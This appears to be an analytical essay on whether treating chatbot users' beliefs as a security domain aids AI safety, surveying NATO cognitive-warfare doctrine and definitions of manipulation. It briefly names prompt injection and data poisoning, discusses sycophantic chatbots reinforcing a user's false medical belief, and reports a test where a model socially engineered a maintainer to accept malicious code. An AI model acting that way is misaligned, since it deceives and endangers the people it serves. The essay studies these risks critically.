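# Does treating user beliefs as a security domain help or distort AI safety?

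## What it means to treat beliefs as a security domain

Cognitive security is the protection of people's beliefs and reasoning from hostile or hazardous influence. The term has a history in defence circles. *Protecting people from disinformation requires a cognitive security proving ground* (2021), a commentary in the American military-technology outlet C4ISRNET, described malicious influence operations as threats to cognitive security and said the US government was organising to meet them. Armed forces also write about cognitive warfare, or efforts to gain an advantage by changing how an adversary's people think, decide and act. Definitions vary, and some military writers want the mind to count as a domain of operations, alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

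Some people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, now use similar words about chatbot users. They do so because talking to a chatbot has become an ordinary way to form an opinion, and chatbots can be good at changing minds. The UK government's AI Security Institute has run dozens of studies of such influence, with over 80,000 participants. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

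Treating beliefs as a security domain means seeing them as an asset that adversaries attack and that someone must defend. A chatbot that misleads its users could also be treated as a matter of consumer protection, product safety, public health or education, and each framing would suggest somewhat different culprits and remedies.

### The parts of a threat model

The framing's main tool is the threat model, a structured account of what needs protection, from whom, how it could be harmed, and what would prevent that harm. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the exercise to four questions about what people are building, how it might fail, how they plan to respond, and whether their response was good enough.

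Suppose a hospital keeps patient records on a network. The records are the asset, and the adversary might be a criminal gang that wants a ransom. The gang gains access by emailing a nurse a malicious attachment that exploits a vulnerability, such as a flaw in software that nobody has updated. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the hospital, that includes every inbox, login page and connected device. Mitigations are measures that lower the risk, such as software updates, backups and tighter access rules.

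Engineers decide which risks deserve money by combining the likelihood of a harmful event with the size of the harm. When there is an adversary, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* bases the likelihood on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. The guide also describes "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a defence by changing their timing, target or method. This adaptation is a large part of what separates security from ordinary safety engineering, which deals with hazards such as floods that don't seek out weaknesses in a defence.

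Carried over to a person's beliefs, the parts look roughly like this:

| Part | Hospital network | A person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Patient records | Accurate beliefs, sound reasoning, or control over both |
| Adversary | Criminal gang | Foreign state, fraudster, unscrupulous seller, possibly an AI system |
| Access | Malicious email | News feeds, search results, chatbot conversations |
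| Vulnerability | Outdated software | Trust in fluent answers, fatigue, the wish to be right |
| Attack surface | Every inbox, login page and device | Every source the person consults, and the sources behind those |
| Mitigation | Updates, backups, access rules | Source checks, changes to the model, teaching, removal of content |

The analogy is weakest in the row for the asset. *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions in use. A recent one describes cognitive security as having "trusted boundaries" that protect cognitive assets against all unauthorised influence or access. Allred and colleagues prefer a definition based on accuracy: the degree to which people use constructive, true information over other information to reach judgments and decisions that fit the facts. It matters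 a good deal whether a defender protects boundaries or accuracy, because someone who refuses to read anything that conflicts with his opinions has strong boundaries but may still have poor judgment.

A network administrator can also compare a corrupted file with a backup, but a defender of beliefs has no equivalent record of what a person ought to believe, and a healthy mind changes constantly under other people's influence. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) extends the classic security goals (confidentiality, integrity and availability) with trust, meaning checks on claims to knowledge, and autonomy, meaning that people keep their agency when AI mediates a decision. These are sensible goals, but the defender must still work out when a person has lost autonomy and when she has simply changed her mind.

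The concept of vulnerability does not transfer cleanly from computers to minds either. Schneier (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, recommended a scheme by K. Melton that describes the mind in five layers, much like a computer system. Melton places most "cognitive exploits" in a layer called the NeuroCompiler, a new name for the fast, automatic interpretation that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. One reader replied that the computer-brain metaphor was "doing a lot of unpaid labor". The reader has a point, because a hospital loses nothing when it fixes a software flaw, but a person who stopped trusting what others told her would lose the way she learned most of what she knows. Even the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy, a catalogue of such exploits, calls the term "vulnerabilities" misleading and uses "potentialities for misuse" instead.

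Security also depends on who has permission to change what. On a network, the owner's access rules settle this. The nearest equivalent for a mind is consent, and Cognitive Attack Taxonomy's *CATv.2.0* defines the cognitive attack surface as all the routes for manipulating a system's information processing without informed consent. Someone who opens a chatbot has consented to a conversation and presumably hopes it will change some of her beliefs, but whether she has consented to a particular change depends on how the chatbot brought it about.

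### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and sycophancy

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons and evidence they can assess. A pharmacist who shows a customer a drug's trial results is persuading in this sense. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that the persuader's goals must be transparent and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

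Manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment instead of informing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists everyday tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's. Several of these work without any false statements.

Deception aims at false belief, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* classes it as a special case of manipulation. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition under which an AI system can deceive through true statements or strategic omission. For example, a seller can deceive by accurately reporting the one favourable study of a product and leaving out the nine unfavourable ones. The definition distinguishes persuaders from deceivers by whether they act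 as though the claim were true, so researchers can apply it to a system's behaviour without settling whether the system has beliefs. However, a system that browbeats users into believing something it treats as true counts as a persuader, so a test for deception alone would miss it.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It can arise because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Whether it counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intent. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential philosophical account treats manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be the norms of belief, desire or emotion. A model that drifts into agreement is probably not attempting this. Yet the user's belief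 then rests on a wish to be right instead of on evidence, and a definition based on effects would count that as manipulation.

These boundaries are blurry in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Taken literally, this definition would count most good medical advice as manipulation, since few patients could reconstruct the evidence behind a prescription, even though they are usually right to take it.

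### The case from within AI safety

The worry is older than the current vocabulary. *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a 2018 post by Wei Dai listed in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* index, starts from the known tendency of machine-learning systems to fail on inputs crafted to confuse them and on situations unlike those they trained on. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI sincerely trying to help might put people in situations where their values gave more or less random answers, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

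Dai's other problem, which the post treats separately, was deliberate manipulation. Only this one involves someone who wants the harm, and the post's argument about it is still one of the better ones for a security approach. A manipulative AI has an easy target to optimise, because its operator can check whether the victim now holds the desired view. A defending AI has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which is much harder to specify. If that is right, attack will tend to improve faster than defence. Other researchers answered that people can step back and reason explicitly when something looks wrong, and that the remedies for human error look quite different from those for software flaws. Dai doubted that explicit reasoning would hold up against much stronger optimisation.

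In *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2026) groups these concerns under cognitive security, which he defines as "the ability of humans to maintain control over their beliefs and actions." He warns that AI could become very good at persuading people of arbitrary positions, that interacting with it could make people lose touch with reality, and that it could become very effective at blackmail or at fabricating convincing falsehoods. He already sees early signs in leading models that match humans at political persuasion, in users who developed delusional beliefs after long conversations, and in a fraud in which people impersonating executives of the engineering firm Arup on a video call got an employee to wire them 25.6 million dollars.

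Steinhardt expects the problem to grow. Many of today's victims were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental illness, but he thinks more capable systems will affect more people, "in the worst case, everyone". Governments, advertisers and AI developers have motives to exploit whatever weaknesses appear. He also argues that child-safety advocates would be strong political allies for independent evaluation of AI systems. By his account, they were the main group that blocked a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the US.

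The political argument is stronger than the forecast because it depends on fewer assumptions. Evaluations that protect children would be worth having even if most adults turned out to be hard to fool. The forecast needs evidence that more people become susceptible as models improve, and harm to vulnerable users doesn't show this. Steinhardt plausibly reasons that if AI can exploit adults, it can exploit children, but its ability to exploit children would not show that it can exploit adults. The alliance may also create a problem, because child protection assumes that the protector may overrule the protected, which is harder to justify with adults. One reader of the post also objected to the word "control", arguing that people only ever influence their own beliefs, as do mentors, peers and advertisers. A standard of full control would classify everyone as insecure all the time.

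Yin and Heng co-direct the Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, they considered the terms "cognitive liberty", "cognitive safety" and "mental privacy". They chose "security" because people can build these technologies with malicious intent, adapt them for hazardous influence or turn them to misaligned goals, and because the word's technical history implies continuing attention to design, vulnerability and repair. They also use the word in a relational sense, to mean the security of knowing that other people care what happens to you.

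Yin and Heng chose "security" over "liberty", "privacy" and "safety", each of which would have framed the problem differently. "Liberty" usually implies that the state or an employer is the likely wrongdoer and that people need a right against them. "Privacy" concerns what others can learn about a mind, and "safety" covers harm whether or not anyone intends it. "Security" emphasizes malice, and in national politics it tends to imply that the state is the protector. Yin and Heng add that attacks on reasoning are extremely hard to detect, since the victim would need the compromised faculties to notice. People who have watched a friend fall for a con will recognise this, but the general claim is hard to test, and it gives people a ready excuse to discount what others say about their own minds.

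### One false belief, three causes

Ana, a hypothetical woman with high blood pressure, asks a chatbot about a herbal supplement and comes away falsely believing that the supplement can replace her tablets. She could have formed this belief in at least three ways.

In version (a), the seeded web, a supplement maker has filled the internet with false articles, and the chatbot finds and repeats them. INCYBER NEWS (2026), a French cybersecurity outlet, describes language models as a new cognitive attack surface for similar reasons. Its examples include data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will read. The seeded web clearly fits every part of the threat model. The supplement maker is the adversary, the open web gives it access, and better source checks would be a mitigation.

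In version (b), the steered chatbot, the company that deploys the chatbot has told it to favour the supplement. This takes only a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not normally see. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it, and that instructing them to give only accurate information sharply reduced the effect. As for motive, Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* points to OpenAI's announcement in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the unpaid version of ChatGPT, and warns of a future in which AI companies profit from manipulating users. Advertising is evidence of an incentive to steer users, but not of secret steering. If a company did steer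 its chatbot, Ana would have been misled by the party with legitimate control of the system, without any break-in.

In version (c), the agreeable chatbot, Ana already half believes in the supplement. She mentions that the tablets make her tired and that a friend is convinced the herbs work. The model expresses sympathy, then agrees with her, and she becomes surer each time it agrees. No one planted anything or gave an improper instruction, and no one gains from her mistake, except perhaps in the loose sense that contented users come back.

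Only version (a) has an outside attacker. Ana cannot tell which version she is in, because the words on her screen could be the same in each. To find out, an investigator would have to look at the retrieved articles, the system prompt and the model's behaviour with other users.

A defender of the security framing can fairly reply that competent security work never assumed an attacker. NIST counts human error, structural failure and natural disaster among its sources of threat, and notes that a server can go offline because of a hostile attack, a malicious administrator, an administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. On that broad view, Ana's three versions all belong in one risk assessment, but the method changes with the cause. When a threat has no adversary, NIST estimates its likelihood from historical evidence and other data rather than from anyone's intent. For the agreeable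 chatbot, that would mean counting how often models endorse users' mistakes. It therefore matters a lot whether people who speak of cognitive security mean risk in this broad sense or defence against enemies.

With AI, the model itself may be an adversary, which older security work did not have to consider. AISI describes a test in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering to try to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. Unlike the merely agreeable chatbot, that model was trying to influence a person's beliefs to achieve a goal.

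### What would count as help, and as distortion

The security framing helps if it reveals harms that people would otherwise miss. The seeded web may be one example. A developer who checked the chatbot's answers about supplements in January would find nothing wrong if the false articles appeared in March, whereas a threat modeller would ask in advance who stood to gain by planting them. But the framing has no advantage if a consumer regulator or an ordinary accuracy test would have found the same problem just as soon.

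Treating beliefs as a security domain should also help people rank influences by likelihood and harm, and give some of them low priority. It should produce tests that a system can fail. The VUB professor Vincent Ginis, for instance, has called for measurements of flattery, persuasive power and behavioural influence before companies deploy models widely. A flattery test would apply directly to the agreeable chatbot, so the language of attack and defence can still lead to useful work on a harm that has no attacker.

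The distortion would start with blaming the wrong cause. If investigators expect an enemy, they may search for foreign articles when the fault lies in a company's instructions or a model's training. That mistake can easily lead to the wrong remedy, since cleaning up the web doesn't help Ana if the chatbot was steered or merely agreeable. In Small Wars Journal's *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Alessia Dorigoni makes a related point about military usage, that operations that exploit confirmation bias work differently from those that overload attention and need different countermeasures. A remedy can also do harm. Teaching Ana to distrust everything a chatbot tells her would protect her from the false claim about herbs, but she would also distrust the true one about her tablets.

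The gravest possible distortion is unaccountable power over opinion. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent. In *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005), Nissenbaum distinguished a computer scientist's idea of security, centred on individuals, from one that reflects the concerns of national security agencies and corporate owners of intellectual property. She compared them using securitisation theory, which describes how presenting an issue as a grave threat can justify measures outside normal politics. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), Hansen and Nissenbaum argued that the security of networks and individuals gains its political importance from its links to the state, society, the nation and the economy. In *Desecuritising cybersecurity*, Burton and Lain connect the national-security approach with over-classification of threats and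 neglect of the internet's wider social harms.

Defending beliefs carries a different kind of risk, because the defender has to decide which influences are hostile. Yin and Heng leave open which institutions, "if any", should bear that responsibility. An agency with the power to remove false articles about a supplement could also remove true ones, and Ana would have no easy way to notice. A company could run the defence instead, but in version (b) Ana needs protection from the company.

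## What military doctrine says about cognitive warfare

Military writers start from cases like the seeded web, in which someone hostile sets out to change what people believe. NATO has published a good deal about cognitive warfare since 2020, but its documents differ on what the term means and whether the alliance itself intends to wage it. They also differ in authority. Doctrine, in the strict sense, is the approved publications on how NATO's forces should operate. Most of the writing on cognitive warfare consists instead of studies, proposals and magazine articles by officers and officials, often with a notice that the views are not NATO's own.

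### The proposal for a sixth domain

The idea of adding the mind to the five existing domains came from the Innovation Hub of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops the alliance's future capabilities. In early 2020 Hervé Le Guyader, a French engineer, recommended in an essay for the command that the "human mind" become NATO's next domain of operations. At the command's request, he and August Cole wrote a sequel as fiction, in which a professor explains to a general why the new domain should be "human" and not merely "cognitive".

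François du Cluzel (2021), a retired French lieutenant colonel who managed projects at the hub, argued at greater length that NATO should recognise people as a domain too, because forces act on land or at sea to affect people. He tentatively defined this domain as the sphere in which operations target the cognitive capacities of individuals or communities and "tamper with their reasoning capacities" to gain control of their decisions. The definition describes acts against other people, as du Cluzel openly acknowledged. He thought NATO would have to protect its own decision-making and develop the means to harm its opponents'.

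Le Guyader considered whether cognition formally counts as a domain of operations in a chapter of *Cognitive Warfare* (2022), the proceedings of a NATO scientific meeting in Bordeaux, edited by Claverie, Prébot and colleagues. He had trouble finding a definition of the term in NATO doctrine, so he borrowed six criteria from Patrick Allen and Dennis Gilbert of Johns Hopkins University, who had written them to argue for a rival candidate, the "information sphere". A domain must require unique capabilities, and no other domain may fully encompass it. Friendly and opposing forces must both be able to operate in it, and one side must be able to control it. It must also offer synergy with other domains and opportunities for asymmetric action across them.

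Le Guyader judged that the human domain met all six criteria, but that a cognitive domain would probably fail because it lies wholly inside the human one. He needed an argument about control but gave none. An air force controls the sky when enemy aircraft can no longer fly in it, but no democracy should want the equivalent control over a population's thinking. He also wrote that the human sciences "encompass all of the five existing domains", but if so, land and sea would fail for the same reason as cognition.

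The label mattered because once NATO recognises a domain of operations, it starts work on doctrine, training, equipment and personnel for it. Le Guyader wanted the replacement for the alliance's AWACS radar aircraft, due in 2035, to cover all six domains, and du Cluzel recommended the declaration partly to raise awareness among member states. The proposal was therefore also a bid for attention and money, though the threat may still be real.

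NATO's *Cognitive Warfare*, the Chief Scientist's 2025 research report, states that cognition "is not recognized as a separate domain" and calls cognitive warfare a "cross-cutting effect dimension". On this view, planners of an operation at sea or in cyberspace should consider how it affects people's thinking. However, Krewson (2025), in *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept*, reports that participants at a NATO communicators' conference in September 2025 wanted the alliance to treat the cognitive threat as a contested domain in its own right.

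### From understanding the enemy to fighting for minds

NATO's 2021 Warfighting Capstone Concept, its long-term guide to military development, made "cognitive superiority" one of five priorities. The term originally referred to understanding the operating environment and potential adversaries so that commanders can anticipate, think, decide and act, according to the passage reproduced in the Chief Scientist's report. Armies have always wanted this kind of understanding, which has little to do with what civilians believe.

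The concept of cognitive warfare brought civilians into military doctrine. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023) defined it as activities, carried out alongside other instruments of power, that influence, protect or disrupt the thinking of individuals and groups to gain an advantage. One of its examples was China's control of its domestic media, partly because this gives foreigners biased views of Chinese citizens. A definition that covers domestic censorship because of its effect on foreigners' opinions is so broad that it is hard to say what it excludes.

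The command was meanwhile writing a formal Cognitive Warfare Concept. In *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024), it listed among its aims protecting military decision-making, "proactively shaping the information environment" and strengthening public trust in NATO. The last aim is in tension with the first, because an organisation that defends people against manipulation while trying to win their trust has an interest in what they believe about it, and may easily mistake hostility to itself for the work of an enemy.

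In Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's cognitive warfare concept, and Peter Clarke, a principal author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, describe the concept as recently approved. It now defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority". Krewson and Clarke insist on the change from activity to fight because propaganda is only an instrument of cognitive warfare, just as a torpedo is an instrument of submarine warfare. The new wording avoids some confusion, but it has a drawback. A government can ask whether it is carrying out an activity and decide to stop, but it cannot opt out of a fight that, by definition, goes on wherever anyone contests how people think. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design*, the German researchers Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal have criticized the NATO concept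 for "conceptual stretching".

The documents are least consistent about offence. The Chief Scientist's report says that NATO's research studies take a "purely defensive posture". In its foreword, Chief Scientist Steen Søndergaard calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare", and says that one reason to study cognition is to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the defensive claim covers only the research organisation's studies. But knowledge of how to disrupt a commander's judgment is useful to either side, and other officials have been blunter. In a volume edited by Claverie and colleagues, General Eric Autellet, then deputy chief of the French armed forces, wrote that France must be able to "penetrate" its adversaries' brains and make them act as it wishes.

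Krewson and Clarke set the clearest limits. They argue that defending the public at home, which they call the Sovereign Shield, should remain a national task under civilian leadership, because a military that polices its own population's beliefs "has already abandoned the democratic values it exists to defend". Their Alliance Sword would be a collective military effort directed abroad. It would mostly use true statements under NATO's own name and reserve deception for military opponents. They also want commanders to have standing authority in peacetime, so that governments need not approve each action, much as they do not approve each interception of an aircraft over the Baltic. But a message is harder to keep on one side of a border than an aircraft, because a message for foreign readers can reach readers at home within seconds.

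### How influence is supposed to work

The Chief Scientist's report sorts the effects of cognitive warfare by scale. An adversary can alter an individual's attitudes and decisions, undermine trust and create polarisation between groups, or weaken a society's commitment to the rule of law. These effects spread from person to person through digital connections. Krewson concludes that an adversary does not need to defeat an army if it can persuade citizens to withhold their support from it.

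Krewson's main example is the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. Russian media, diplomats and networks of automated accounts spread doubts about what had happened, for instance by suggesting that the footage was staged. The United States backed away from military strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. Krewson treats the hesitation as an intended effect of the campaign. But she also mentions the mistrust left by false claims about Iraqi weapons, which could have made governments hesitate even without the Russian campaign.

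Much of the doctrine explains such effects with the OODA loop, which the American strategist John Boyd devised to describe decisions under pressure. A commander *observes* a column of trucks, *orients* herself by working out whether it is a supply convoy or the start of an attack, *decides* on a response and *acts*. The result gives her something new to observe. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, argues in *Cognitive Warfare* (Vandier, 2025) that adversaries now target orientation, and he calls this the weaponisation of Boyd's insight. An enemy who cannot hide the trucks may still supply so many explanations for them that the commander loses an hour working out what they are for.

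Krewson and Clarke see the same method in Russia's response to the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Russia put out dozens of accounts, including that the British had staged it and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. None was plausible, but they think the aim was to make the truth seem unknowable. The loop fits this case fairly well, because allied governments had to decide whether to retaliate, but it fits ordinary belief less well. Someone can hold a mistaken view about a foreign war for years without having to act on it, so there may be no decision for an adversary to delay.

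Biases are the vulnerabilities in this model. Du Cluzel says that people take shortcuts when they have too much information, believe statements they have heard before, and accept a claim that comes with evidence without checking whether the evidence is authentic. He regards confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and believing support for what one already thinks, as probably the most damaging. People do have these failings, but the doctrine tends to exaggerate them. Du Cluzel also writes that the brain cannot tell whether particular information is right or wrong, which would make intelligence analysis pointless. Krewson writes that logical reasoning drives 2 to 15 per cent of thinking, but acknowledges that the figures are debated. The Three Swords' *Cognitive Warfare* (2023), an article by a Dutch naval officer in the magazine of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, says that five to ten per cent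 of decisions are rational, but it cites no source, and it isn't clear how anyone would count rational decisions.

The same article also lists political vulnerabilities, including liberal democratic government and rising populism. It attributes populism to people feeling that institutions do not hear them. Krewson names the openness of NATO's societies as a vulnerability, and Vandier calls "every public debate" a potential battleground. Both say that the defence must respect democratic values. Calling political discontent a vulnerability, like a flaw in a computer network, suggests that it is a fault to repair, but voters who think their government ignores them may be right.

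Military writers on cognitive warfare treat artificial intelligence mainly as a force multiplier. In *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Giordano (2026) argues that AI lets an attacker divide a population into small segments, adjust a story in real time, run large numbers of fake accounts and fabricate experts or evidence. It can also help defenders, for example by spotting coordinated accounts. Krewson gives the real example of GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose leaked documents the *New York Times* reported on in 2025. The company claimed to track more than 180,000 accounts on X in Hong Kong, and it had built profiles of over 2,000 American political figures. Krewson also imagines an attacker who reads a man's smartwatch data and times a message for when he is tired or has just quarrelled with his wife.

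A hostile actor directs the AI in all these examples. Krewson discusses apps that companies design to be addictive, but she treats them as a weakness that makes people more susceptible to an adversary's influence. Under this doctrine, a chatbot that persuades Ana to trust herbs merely by agreeing with her would probably also count as an opening for an adversary, even though she could stop taking her tablets without any adversary exploiting it. The seeded web fits the doctrine much better. The Chief Scientist's report lists both human and artificial cognition as targets, so false articles that mislead the chatbot and then Ana would qualify twice, provided the supplement maker is considered an adversary.

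The report recommends degrading adversaries' capabilities, building resilience so that people can withstand and recover from attacks, and improving human and technological cognition beyond its present level. Degrading capabilities requires an adversary, but better judgment or a more accurate chatbot could help Ana however her false belief arose.

### The older arts of influence

NATO already had staff whose job was to influence minds. Psychological operations, or PsyOps, use planned communication to change the perceptions, attitudes and behaviour of audiences the alliance has approved. Information operations, or InfoOps, is a staff function that advises commanders and coordinates activities meant to affect an opponent's will, understanding and capability. In an example from Krewson and Clarke, a force wants enemy soldiers to give up. PsyOps specialists write leaflets saying that the soldiers'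 commanders have abandoned them, and InfoOps planners arrange a bombardment that makes the abandonment feel real.

Cognitive warfare is meant to be wider than either. According to the Chief Scientist's report, it may use any means, need not target a specific audience, and may aim to cause chaos without its planners knowing what behaviour will result. Krewson and Clarke use an action's purpose to decide whether it counts as cognitive warfare. A commander who destroys a bridge to show the townspeople that their government cannot protect them is engaged in the cognitive fight, but if he destroys it to cut a supply route, any loss of public confidence is a by-product.

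This distinction makes sense for a planner, who knows the purpose of destroying the bridge. It helps an investigator much less, because the rubble looks the same in both cases. The Dutch officer's article makes a different distinction, between PsyOps, which address the conscious mind, and cognitive attacks, which bypass it to reach the subconscious. That would exclude much of what the other authors describe. People read the Salisbury stories consciously, for example, and some presumably thought hard about which to believe.

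### China, Russia and the United States

Du Cluzel says that China defines cognitive warfare even more broadly than Russia does. China's "cognitive domain operations" aim for "mind superiority", and their stated purposes include ideological penetration and destroying an enemy's morale and cohesion. They range from shaping public opinion in peacetime to disrupting decisions in war. Chinese strategists also draw on brain science and biotechnology, and the military scientist He Fuchu predicted that the human brain would become a new combat space. The strategists expect the speed and complexity of future war to overload their own commanders, which helps explain an interest in human enhancement and in joining people more closely to machines.

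Russian *reflexive control* is a narrower and in some ways more precise idea. The controller chooses the decision he wants an opponent to make, then supplies true and false information that will lead the opponent to make it while believing the choice was his own. Suppose an army wants its enemy to keep reserves in the north. It might move trucks north, let the enemy intercept a misleading telephone call, and rely on the enemy general's known caution. Because the trucks are real, a check for false statements would catch only part of the operation. Du Cluzel reports that the idea has since broadened into "perception management", which uses modern information technology.

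His summary is an outsider's, written in a study urging NATO to catch up, and it may make both countries' thinking look tidier than it is. The differences are still useful, because reflexive control has a definite test of success, whether the opponent makes the intended decision, while "mind superiority" and "cognitive superiority" have no comparable test.

In its report on the 2026 defence bill, the US Senate Armed Services Committee found that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on cognitive warfare and that the military services remained unclear about how to define it, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. The committee asked the Pentagon for a report on the subject. Maher (2025), in *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*, recorded that the committee had released its own report in July 2025 with a bill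 that would also require teams to test military uses of AI. SamSearch's *Department of War Establishes Framework for Cognitive Warfare Practices* says that the 2026 defence act then required the Pentagon to define the term, and expects contracts for technology and training.

Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (2026) takes a broader American view. It divides the battlefield into biological, psychological and social dimensions, with weapons that range from drugs and directed energy to messages and memes. An attacker might target one senior commander to redirect an army, or divide a population until its leaders can no longer carry out good decisions. The essay takes the Senate committee's criticism as confirmation that "neurocognitive targeting" has become scientific fact, but a finding that the Pentagon lacks a strategy and the capability to carry it out doesn't show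 that any particular weapon works.

Some American proposals concern the country's own forces. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a section on a "cognitive performance enhancement program" for special operations. The program belongs with the part of NATO's agenda that seeks to improve cognition, and may have nothing to do with persuasion.

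### Plans, budgets and results

Doctrine is good evidence of what armed forces want to do and how they categorise the world. NATO's interest in cognitive warfare goes beyond rhetoric, since by April 2025 its science organisation had set up 20 related research activities with more than 200 experts from 26 allied and partner countries. Spending can also show whether actual priorities match stated ones. Krewson and Clarke report that NATO agreed on requirements for strategic communications capabilities, but that members have left most of them unmet. Vandier cites an estimate that Russia spends up to two billion dollars a year on cognitive warfare. Even if that figure is right, it measures effort rather than effect, and it depends heavily on what the estimator chose to include.

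The doctrine does not establish that these methods work, and its case studies are weak evidence. Krewson describes insurgents in Mozambique who used online propaganda and false claims of territory to empty towns before attacking them. She says online rumours caused many of the more than 400,000 people displaced by 2020 to leave their homes. But the insurgents were also assassinating local leaders, which gave people good reason to take rumours seriously. Her source for the online campaign of 2019 to 2021 dates from 2015, before the campaign began. In Taiwan, GoLaxy's system recommended narratives to weaken the Democratic Progressive Party in the 2024 elections, but the party's candidate still won the presidency. He might have won by more without the campaign, but readers cannot tell from Krewson's account.

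The evidence for NATO's own success is a little better, because the response to the Salisbury poisoning was visible. Britain published intelligence identifying Russian military intelligence as the culprit, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. Krewson and Clarke contrast this with the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, when Britain took nearly a decade to release what it knew and no coalition formed. Prompt disclosure probably helped, but relations with Russia had also deteriorated badly between the two cases, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of disclosure. The expulsions were also government decisions, which are a poor guide to how easily anyone can change the beliefs of a whole population.

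Krewson and Clarke call the empirical record for influence operations "thin" and note that publishing intelligence about Russia's plans did not prevent the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They would judge their proposals by whether an adversary's operations become harder and more expensive, which they describe as a lower bar than changing minds. They expect the first formal assessment to discredit any doctrine that promises too much persuasion, so they want the limits of the evidence written into the doctrine.

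## Objections to the idea of cognitive warfare

Krewson and Clarke accept that the evidence for influence operations is thin, but they keep the concept of cognitive warfare. Other writers think the concept itself is flawed and that better evidence would not fix it. Nearly all of these critics have states and armies in mind, so their objections need re-examining before anyone applies them to a woman asking a chatbot about her medication.

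### Whether it is war

The fullest critique is Samuel Žilinčík's *Cognitive warfare* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Security*. Žilinčík, who teaches at the Royal Danish Defence College, starts from the tradition of the Prussian soldier Carl von Clausewitz, in which a conflict becomes a war only when both sides use violence or are resolved to use it. Wars have always included non-violent efforts too, but on this view a campaign of only false posts is not warfare, however hostile the people behind it are.

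Some advocates of the term "cognitive warfare" answer that non-violent means can achieve the same goals as violence. Žilinčík accepts this in principle, but points out that Ukraine's government had to use violence when Russia invaded in 2022. Others redefine violence by its consequences, so that a harmful rumour counts as violence. Žilinčík replies that gossip and a lack of drinking water also harm people, and that such a broad definition would no longer distinguish war from the rest of social life. He also worries that an alliance that expects digital campaigns to decide wars will buy the wrong things.

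Frank Hoffman, formerly of the US National Defense University, gives the best defence of the idea in *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (Irregular Warfare Initiative, 2025). He points out that Clausewitz described war as a clash of wills, and that Chinese and Russian writers plan to use cognitive methods against commanders and their staffs in wartime. That is true, but confusing an enemy general during a battle is already part of ordinary war. Hoffman himself doesn't much like the word "warfare". He concedes that if adversaries targeted only domestic audiences, there would be a strong case that the label over-militarises the problem and distorts the search for solutions.

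People in AI safety mostly speak of security, which does not imply war. Banks have security, for example, but are not at war. Hoffman's concession still applies to anyone in the field who borrows military language, because most chatbot users are civilians.

### How much the term should cover

Elisabeth Dick, in *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, traced the term to 1996 but found that 94 per cent of the scholarly literature had appeared since 2021. She divided that literature into two camps. Minimalists usually use the term for states manipulating information, chiefly against military personnel, and they require intent. Maximalists also count insurgents and terrorists as attackers, whole societies as targets, and physical force as a method, and they do not require explicit intent.

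Dick prefers the broad approach because it matches current military practice and will still fit when new techniques appear. Her own definition covers states or anyone else influencing civilians and soldiers, by any means, "to achieve a strategic advantage". That phrase is hard to reconcile with her view that intent is not essential, since seeking an advantage is an intention.

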